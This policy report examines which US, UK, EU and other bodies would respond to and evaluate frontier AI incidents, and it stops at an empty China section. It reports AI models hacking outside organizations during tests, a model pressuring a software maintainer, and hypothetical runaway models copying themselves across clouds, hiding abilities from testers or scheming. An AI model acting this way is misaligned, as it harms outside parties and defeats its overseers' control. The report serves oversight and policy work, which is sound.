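But an AI agency would have less time to get organized. Eight months before ChatGPT was released, Congress told CISA to collect incident reports. CISA still hadn't finished the rule for collecting them when Mythos was finding flaws in classified government systems.

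## Who would lead the response to an AI emergency?

An AI emergency is a fast-moving event in which a frontier model causes or threatens serious harm across several sectors. The secretary of homeland security would probably coordinate the federal response, with the FBI trying to stop the model and CISA helping its victims. This division of roles comes from two presidential directives that predate frontier AI, and neither gives anyone the power to make a company switch a model off.

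### The general emergency plans

*Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (Bush, 2003) made the secretary of homeland security the "principal Federal official for domestic incident management." The secretary coordinates federal help if another agency or overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for it, if the president orders it, or if more than one federal department becomes substantially involved. An AI emergency would probably meet the last condition within hours.

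Agencies keep their own legal powers under this arrangement. For example, the attorney general leads terrorism investigations, and the secretary of defense keeps command of any troops who help. Bush also said that his directive did not give White House assistants any authority to give orders to agencies.

Disaster declarations mainly bring money and supplies. The Stafford Act of 1988 limits "major disasters" to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions regardless of cause, so an AI model shutting down hospital computers would probably not count. But the president can declare an "emergency" on much broader grounds. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could then send generators and pay for urgent work, but the declaration would not give it authority over a cloud company.

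### The plan for cyber incidents

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) covers cyber incidents specifically. His adviser Lisa Monaco said it would help answer a question she often heard from victims, "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. The text, in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), names a lead agency for each of three jobs in a significant incident:

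- Threat response: the FBI investigates, gathers evidence, and tries to find and stop whoever is responsible.
- Asset response: the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims repair their systems and warns others at risk.
- Intelligence support: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence pulls together what the government knows about the threat.

For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include companies. Two agencies can start one by asking for it. The agencies formed one after the 2020 SolarWinds breach, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the think tank CNAS. The group has no commander, and each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment.

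PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that endangers computers or the information on them. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it would cover a runaway model that disrupted other companies' systems. But it might not cover everything such a model could do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, pointed out that an AI agent could also make unauthorized payments or move physical equipment without breaching anyone's network.

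### Which parts still stand

In late 2025 the White House was planning to re-examine PPD-41, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. It has not announced a replacement, so the three-way split appears to remain in effect, although some of the offices behind it no longer exist.

Obama gave the intelligence job to a center, but the intelligence director's office said in August 2025 that it was closing that center. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator "or an equivalent successor" the chair of a separate group of senior officials, which was supposed to set policy during a crisis. The coordinator post ended in 2018. The National Cyber Director seems the natural successor, but a new person has just taken that job.

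Sean Cairncross left his post as White House cyber director in November 2026, during a series of technology outages, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). His first replacement was Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Days later, the White House chose Jay Clayton to run the office while Davies sought Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

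Clayton therefore leads the intelligence agencies, the Super Intelligence Force and, for now, the White House cyber office. This might help in an emergency, because three offices that could disagree share a boss. But one person would have to do three demanding jobs at once, and none of those jobs includes authority over a cloud company. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the Force also has to plan for AI threats without CISA.

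The detailed plan that puts PPD-41 into practice is also out of date. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still described it as a draft after the November outages. The draft grades incidents from white (insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives), and it keeps the FBI and CISA in their 2016 roles.

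### Who took charge in 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*). Under PPD-41, the FBI would lead the investigation of a significant attack. It declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

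The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. It found that three of its models had reached the systems of three outside organizations, after a misunderstanding with a contractor left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic notified all three organizations, two of which had not known that anything was wrong, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The company found no evidence of lasting harm and suspended tests that could reach the public internet.

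Anthropic itself discovered the incidents, told the victims and decided which tests to stop. It started looking for incidents only because a competitor had made a public disclosure. PPD-41 generally leaves victims to notify other companies and the public, which doesn't work well when the victims haven't noticed the incident.

A government body can also lose control of an AI model. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access, and the model acted against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October and said no harm had resulted. If a similar test by an ally disrupted American computers, PPD-41 would offer little guidance beyond coordinating with international partners "as appropriate."

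With the help of AI models, researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. The PHP project released emergency fixes on October 21. CISA then gave federal agencies a few days to install them, according to a headline on the page of Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026). Private websites decided for themselves how to respond. Some large ones, including the BBC's, temporarily limited access. By October 26, nobody had reported mass attacks.

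PHP is the most encouraging of these cases because the people who could repair the software wanted to, and CISA had clear power over the federal computers at risk. But a patch removes a software flaw wherever people install it, and there may be no equivalent for a model already running on someone else's computers.

### A runaway model, hour by hour

Suppose that on a Saturday morning several hospitals and a payment company lose access to their computer systems because an American developer's frontier model is running without authorization on several commercial clouds.

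In the first hour of an AI emergency, probably nobody would know that AI was involved. November's outages included a nationwide halt to flights, a Microsoft failure and trouble on the NSA's classified network, and officials said there was no sign of a coordinated attack. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Matthews that the week was a mix of attacks and outages, some of which she blamed on hurried software updates.

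The payment company has to tell its banks quickly, and a bank generally has 36 hours to report a serious computer incident to its regulator. Hospitals and other critical infrastructure will eventually have 72 hours to report incidents to CISA, but that rule was still pending in late September (Poireault, 2026, *US*). A cloud company can suspend an account that breaks its terms, but at this stage no official can order it to or knows enough to ask.

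By the third hour, one cloud company has identified the model and called the developer. The developer can shut down the computers it controls, but not copies running in other people's accounts. It may eventually have to report the incident to California. The federal guidance from October includes a request to notify the government, and the Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate disclosure, but neither is legally binding. If the developer does call an agency, PPD-41 requires that agency to alert the others rapidly, so which agency it calls first shouldn't matter much.

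The FBI may now have the most useful legal power. With a judge's approval, it can seize property used in a crime, and in 2021 it used a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of private computers. But it needs probable cause to believe that somebody committed a crime. Prosecutors could show this easily if someone had stolen the model. They would have more difficulty if the model had copied itself and no human intended the damage, because hacking law doesn't clearly cover that situation.

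By the sixth hour, the FBI and CISA have asked for a coordination group. The secretary of homeland security is coordinating the wider response, including help for the hospitals. CAISI probably knows more about the model than any of the lead agencies, but PPD-41 gives it no role, so it will join the group only if someone thinks to invite it. The developer's engineers should join too, though the developer may be under investigation.

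The hardest decision might come around the twelfth hour. Two cloud companies have closed the suspicious accounts, but a third can't separate the model from the hospital records on the same servers, and it refuses to shut down the whole data center.

CISA can issue an emergency directive that takes effect within hours, but only to civilian federal agencies and the companies that run systems for them. It could make those agencies disconnect from the cloud, which would protect them but leave the model running. The NSA has similar power over national security systems. The president could declare a national emergency, which makes more than 130 statutory powers available, according to Egan and colleagues. The declaration creates no new powers. Emergency economic powers might reach copies of the model that foreigners were paying for, and a president could try to divert the data center's computers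 under the Defense Production Act. Lawyers would have to work out within hours whether a court would accept either action.

The company would probably give in once officials explained the danger, perhaps after asking for protection from lawsuits. Neither directive specifies who could promise that protection, or who would decide whether stopping the model is worth cutting off the hospitals. The FBI would focus on the model and CISA on the patients, so the disagreement would probably go to the president.

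By the end of the first day, copies of the model are running abroad. The State Department coordinates with other governments, but it has no AI agreement like the nuclear one that Egan and colleagues describe. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined a convention on helping each other in a nuclear emergency. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that governments need agreed thresholds for alerting one another early enough to contain the problem.

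Once the emergency is over, the developer will want to resume work. The October guidance advises it to verify and strengthen its containment first, but no agency has to approve the restart.

### Exercises and proposals

CISA ran two exercises on AI incidents in June and September 2024. The first brought together the FBI, the NSA, companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and observers from four allied countries. The exercises led to a January 2025 guide on how companies can voluntarily share information with CISA. CISA has since cut staff, and some of the people who took part may no longer work there.

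*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the public and Washington to turn on them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that disables banking or the internet. Protecting a company's reputation would not contain its model, but this planning could be useful if it includes whom to call and what to switch off.

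In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told agencies to add AI to CISA's response playbooks. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026), lists as future work the division of responsibilities among developers, the companies that deploy models, and users.

Egan and colleagues propose writing two kinds of playbook in advance. One would set out which legal powers the government could use as a risk emerged, and how officials would keep key decision makers informed. The other would cover the response itself and define an "AI incident" to include attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures of AI systems that threaten infrastructure or national security. They also want regular exercises with companies. A playbook could have saved several hours in the scenario, but it couldn't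 have given officials legal powers that Congress hadn't granted.

They would also create a board to investigate serious AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to compel evidence. They base the idea on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which found that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into government email accounts in 2023. That board had part-time members and couldn't issue subpoenas, and companies became reluctant to help with its last investigation. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

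*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate containment. The agency could then demand information and order other developers to improve their security. That deadline would be too slow for a runaway model, but developers would at least have a legal duty to report incidents.

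### Are all-hazards plans enough?

Emergency managers generally prefer "all-hazards" plans, which deal with the effects of a disaster regardless of its cause. A hospital without working computers needs paper records, extra staff and perhaps somewhere to send its patients, whether the failure was caused by a storm, a criminal or an AI model. People also respond better with procedures they already know. A separate AI plan could add another coordinator and more meetings, and agencies might neglect it as they did the 2016 cyber plan, which went eight years without a substantial revision.

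This argument is persuasive for the effects of an AI emergency but weaker for the cause. General disaster plans have little reason to specify who may order a shutdown, because hazards such as hurricanes can't be shut down. The FBI's cyber procedures are more relevant, but they are mostly written for cases in which agents are looking for a human attacker. A report from the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), argues for emergency protocols designed for autonomous systems that human oversight fails to constrain.

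The two positions are compatible, because Homeland Security could keep the existing structure and add an AI annex. The annex would give CAISI a seat, list a contact at each developer and cloud company who can be reached at night, and name the official who decides on a shutdown. Most of this could be done without a new law, but the power to order a shutdown would probably require one.

Even a good annex would need people to carry it out. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony to two House subcommittees about recent cyber incidents and an outage, emphasized Congress's role in strengthening the country's institutions. An exercise could show what officials need most urgently. If they know whom to call but can't make a reluctant cloud company act, they need more legal power. If they spend the first six hours finding out who is in charge, a better plan and more staff would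 help sooner.

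## Could the Department of Energy take the job?

The Department of Energy has secure buildings, supercomputers and thousands of scientists with security clearances, all of which CAISI would struggle to acquire on its small budget. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the department test the largest AI models whether or not developers agreed. But the department also promotes AI, with help from some of the companies it would test.

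### What the laboratories offer

Three of the department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons. According to Horizon, they have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne host major supercomputers, and the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

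Testers need this expertise to judge whether a model's answers are right. If a model produces a page about bomb design, a physicist without a clearance may not be able to tell a real secret from a plausible mistake, and so might raise a false alarm or miss a serious leak.

### Testing a model for nuclear secrets

The department's best-known evaluation began in April 2024, when its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started testing Anthropic's models. The NNSA couldn't tell Anthropic which nuclear facts were secret, and Anthropic had to protect its model and couldn't share its users' conversations.

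Anthropic and the NNSA started by bringing the model to the testers, using Anthropic's partnership with Amazon's cloud business. NNSA staff then tried to get dangerous answers out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In this kind of setup, testers can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets without showing them to the developer's staff, and the developer doesn't have to give the department a copy of the model to keep.

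After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

They then had to test the classifier without real conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

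The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts would flag none of those 80 almost half the time. Since nearly all real conversations are harmless, even a low error rate could produce many false alarms.

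The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. Anthropic hasn't given a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

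Heidy Khlaaf, an AI scientist with a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater." She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. Her argument is a good reason not to treat the classifier as proof that Claude was ever dangerous. But a model might help a bomb-maker by combining and explaining public information, and people who know the secrets can best judge how close it gets to them.

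The work also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company after President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using its technology. This put a nuclear safety project in doubt.

### The Genesis Mission

The department's largest AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

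By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer called Lux, according to the department's fact sheet. One project aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day. The program also includes weapons work. In June, NNSA (2026) announced an experimental flight test vehicle it developed with the help of AI.

Genesis shows that the department can organize a large AI program quickly. But Genesis is a program for using AI, which is a different job from testing whether commercial models are dangerous.

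### Energy's tasks under NSPM-11

The June 2026 executive order gave the department no tasks, but the White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave it several, mostly shared with other agencies. The Secretary of Energy must use Genesis to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions. The secretary must also work with the Department of War, the intelligence director and the NSA to set up exchanges through which agencies can share data and models.

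The president's science adviser and the budget director were responsible for planning the "AI test range," and the Department of Energy was only one of several agencies they had to work with. They had 90 days to write a plan for secure computing facilities, and the plan should include the range if Congress provides the money. The range is meant "for national security use cases," which suggests a place to try out systems that the government wants to use. NSPM-11 doesn't specify who would run the range or require any developer to send a model there.

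### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give the department a much bigger role. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's law. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. That requirement could be a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

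The department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program, and every covered developer would have to take part. The secretary could require a developer to hand over its code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the model. A developer that didn't comply couldn't release its model to anyone outside the company, even as a free download. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, far more than the penalty for refusing a Defense Production Act survey.

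The department would run classified tests at least as tough as the jailbreaks it expected in the real world, and give each developer a formal report on the results. It would use the tests to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming," or deceiving the people in charge of the system. They also include serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market, and a weapons laboratory has no special knowledge of those subjects.

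The definition of loss of control is broad. It includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators," so an airline's chatbot that gave a customer a recipe might count. The department would have to decide which failures were worth its time.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to recommend to Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would have to cover licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

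The bill doesn't clearly allow the department to block the release of a model that did badly in its tests. The ban on release applies to developers that fail to participate or provide information, and a developer could do both and still have a dangerous model. But the bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for finishing a test, so the department could delay a release for some time by arguing that a developer hasn't fully participated until the tests are over.

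This ambiguity has drawn criticism. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the bill's demand for information, backed by fines, would create a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into an active one. That prediction is plausible because the bill asks the department to recommend rules. Supporters could reply that Congress would still have to pass a law before those recommendations bound anyone.

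The same review noted that the bill provides no new money. By contrast, a failed 2024 bill would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Without extra funding, evaluators would have to compete with Genesis for scientists and computers. Gil has already rebutted reports that the department was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

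The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's page *S. 2938* listed no further action. In September 2026 the sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into other systems. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

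House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX." If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Promoting AI and judging it

The department's enthusiasm for AI is probably the biggest reason to doubt that it should judge AI's risks. When the department launched Genesis, Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised to use the laboratories to make America "the global leader in artificial intelligence," according to the department. Finding a leading American model too dangerous to release could look like a setback for that goal. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar competing duties before Congress broke it up in 1974.

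The department also relies on AI companies for resources. In October 2026, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged the most, $1 billion. OpenAI pledged $200 million, 20 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. An evaluator might hesitate to delay a model from a company whose tools their colleagues use every day.

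Congress could reduce this conflict by giving the evaluators their own budget and a director whom the head of Genesis couldn't overrule. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't do this. Moving the work to the NNSA wouldn't be enough either, because the NNSA uses AI to design hardware. But the NSA, like the department, has a conflict of interest.

### Contractors and regulation

Contractors run all but one of the national laboratories. The University of California, for example, is a partner in the companies that operate Los Alamos and Livermore. This helps the laboratories hire, because they don't have to follow federal pay scales. But a contractor's scientists can only advise on whether to punish a company or hold back its product. A federal official has to decide, and the department would need enough AI experts on its own staff to question what the laboratories told it.

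The laboratories also work for other agencies and clients, and many collaborate with AI companies. The department would need rules to stop scientists from evaluating models they are helping developers improve.

The department has some experience as a regulator. It sets efficiency standards for appliances and decides whether companies may transfer certain nuclear technology abroad. AI models would be harder to regulate than appliances, which change slowly and whose efficiency tests give clear results. A company may update its model every few weeks, and testers may disagree about whether a failure matters. Unless the department learned to make decisions at that speed, companies would complain, with some justification, that it was delaying harmless updates.

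### Hacking and loss of control

The department's cyber work centers on energy. Its cybersecurity office and Argonne National Laboratory use AI to find weaknesses in the electric grid and to study how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Some national laboratories have hacking experts, but moving all model testing to Energy would take the cyber tests away from the NSA, whose staff can better interpret the results.

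Knowledge of nuclear weapons doesn't help much in working out whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. The department could hire people who study this, but it would be competing with CAISI and the developers for them.

The department does have one advantage for testing AI models. Its laboratories have classified networks that don't connect to the public internet. Several of the incidents in the summer of 2026 happened because a model had internet access during a test, so the laboratories could be a safer place to find out what a model does when it tries to escape. However, a model might behave differently if it could tell that it was in an isolated laboratory.

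### The five tests of ownership

The table scores the department as it is now and as it would be if the bill became law.

| Test | Today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Protects nuclear weapons secrets, but has no general duty to evaluate frontier models | Yes, for seven years |
| Legal power | Over nuclear weapons secrets | Over developers that don't cooperate, but not clearly over dangerous models |
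| Information | From willing companies | Yes, but mostly when it asks |
| Staff | Strong on weapons, weaker on hacking and loss of control | The same, unless Congress adds money |
| Someone to answer | The secretary, but not for frontier models in general | The secretary, with yearly reports to Congress |

The bill includes the power to demand a model's weights, but it is weak on information because it doesn't require developers to report adverse AI incidents, even though it defines them. If a model escaped its test environment a month after the department finished evaluating it, the developer would have to answer the secretary's questions, but the secretary might not know to ask any. Aircraft manufacturers, by comparison, must report certain failures to the FAA without being asked.

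Congress could fairly easily add an incident-reporting duty to the bill. Giving the department expertise in every risk on the list would be harder, and may not be necessary. The laboratories already lend their experts to CAISI through the TRAINS task force, so they could test models for nuclear and other weapons risks while another agency decided what to do about the results. That agency would still need the power to make developers submit their models.

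## How do the United Kingdom, the European Union and China assign responsibility?

No American agency has a clear legal power to make a developer submit a frontier model for testing. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, has had that power since August 2026. The United Kingdom has a strong government team for testing models but, like the United States, relies on companies to cooperate. China makes companies register AI services before offering them to the public, and divides the work among several ministries.

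### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign counterpart to CAISI. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the science department renamed the institute in early 2025 and added a team on criminal misuse, amid signs that the government was paying less attention to safety.

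The AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, far more than CAISI, and employs more than 100 technical staff. It has tested frontier models for dangers to national security and public safety since it opened, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Like CAISI, it can get help from officials who handle secret information. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that it works with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

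But the institute cannot make a developer do anything. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation has limits. A company can withhold a model until after its release, keep quiet about an incident, or ignore the institute's assessment when its own is more favorable. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, developers have no duty to report incidents, and no official has adequate powers to halt a release.

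The first gap listed is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable. The institute can measure how much a model helps a hacker, but someone else has to decide how much help is too much. The committee thinks this decision belongs to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said Labour would make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and the government later promised to turn the institute into a statutory body, according to the campaign group ControlAI. By November 2026 Parliament had passed no law on frontier AI, and the promised bill had not appeared.

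In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister replied that a series of regulations already covers AI "at the point of use," according to Westminster Brief. Under this approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in hospital equipment and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This is reasonable for ordinary products, but a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test hasn't reached a point of use. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has also struggled to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

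In October the government tried a quicker route by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Inspectors would have some leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices there. They would have much less over a Chinese developer that puts its model online for anyone to download.

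The bill had not become law by the end of November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, summarizes the bill's tougher rules for hospitals, energy and water companies and data centers, but lists no powers over AI developers. In the same announcement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking those developers to be transparent and offering them the institute's help.

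#### A new home for the institute

Burnham took office in July 2026 and broke up the science department within days. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the AI Security Institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Online safety and telecommunications went to the culture department, and science went to the business department.

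The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that the old department had made sense because it brought related policies together. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department still had no new place in government. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered across government. For frontier AI, however, the move put the institute closer to the person who can settle disputes between departments.

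Britain's cyber experts mostly work outside the institute. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organizations defend their computers. It is planning with the institute how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government is also looking at how companies could report near-misses, and whether the cyber bill could better protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control. GCHQ therefore supports a civilian tester, whereas the June 2026 executive order gave the main American decision to the NSA.

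It is fairly clear which politicians answer for the institute, but less clear who directs its work. Narayan attends Cabinet and leads a new AI Taskforce, which reports to him and to the country's top civil servant. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government* (July 2026). Jade Leung is the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

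The Taskforce's main aims are economic growth and better public services. The office that houses the institute therefore also promotes AI.

Parliament hasn't adjusted its oversight to the move either. The committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth* examines the business department, which doesn't run the institute. When one of the institute's tests went wrong in July, the institute conducted the investigation itself.

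### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives much of the responsibility to the AI Office. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models across all 27 member states.

The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk." A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since August 2, 2025, these developers have also had to test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

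A code of practice sets the deadlines for incident reports, and developers can sign it as one way to show that they follow the law. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

For a year the Commission could not enforce any of this. It gained its main powers on August 2, 2026, and Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article of the Act:

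- Article 91: demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92: evaluate a model and, if necessary, demand access to it.
- Article 93: order a developer to correct a problem, which can include withdrawing the model from the market.
- Article 101: impose fines.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

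A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is following the rules, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It is not required to test every frontier model before release.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The amendment did not postpone enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models.

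#### First steps in enforcement

On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, found the office's approach before August very cooperative.

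By October the EU was looking into the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterward, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

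Euronews also asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's preamble supports both answers. One sentence excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market. Another says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a court relied on the first sentence, the AI Office might have no authority over an escape by an unreleased model, even if the model damaged computers in Europe. The same problem could arise with a model that a developer never sells and uses only for its own research.

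Staffing is another weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about how much computing power a company used. The Act lets the Commission hire outside experts to evaluate a model, which might help until the unit grows.

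#### National security

Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The AI Office can ask a developer whether its model is good at finding software flaws, but it can't order a French or German intelligence agency to compare the developer's results with secret hacking techniques, a comparison the NSA can make internally.

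Member states can do some of this work themselves. France, for example, has an AI evaluation institute under the prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security. But many governments have been slow to set up even the ordinary national authorities. According to Gao, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for the parts of the Act that member states enforce.

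The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss the commissioners as a group, though not one at a time. A company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine.

### China

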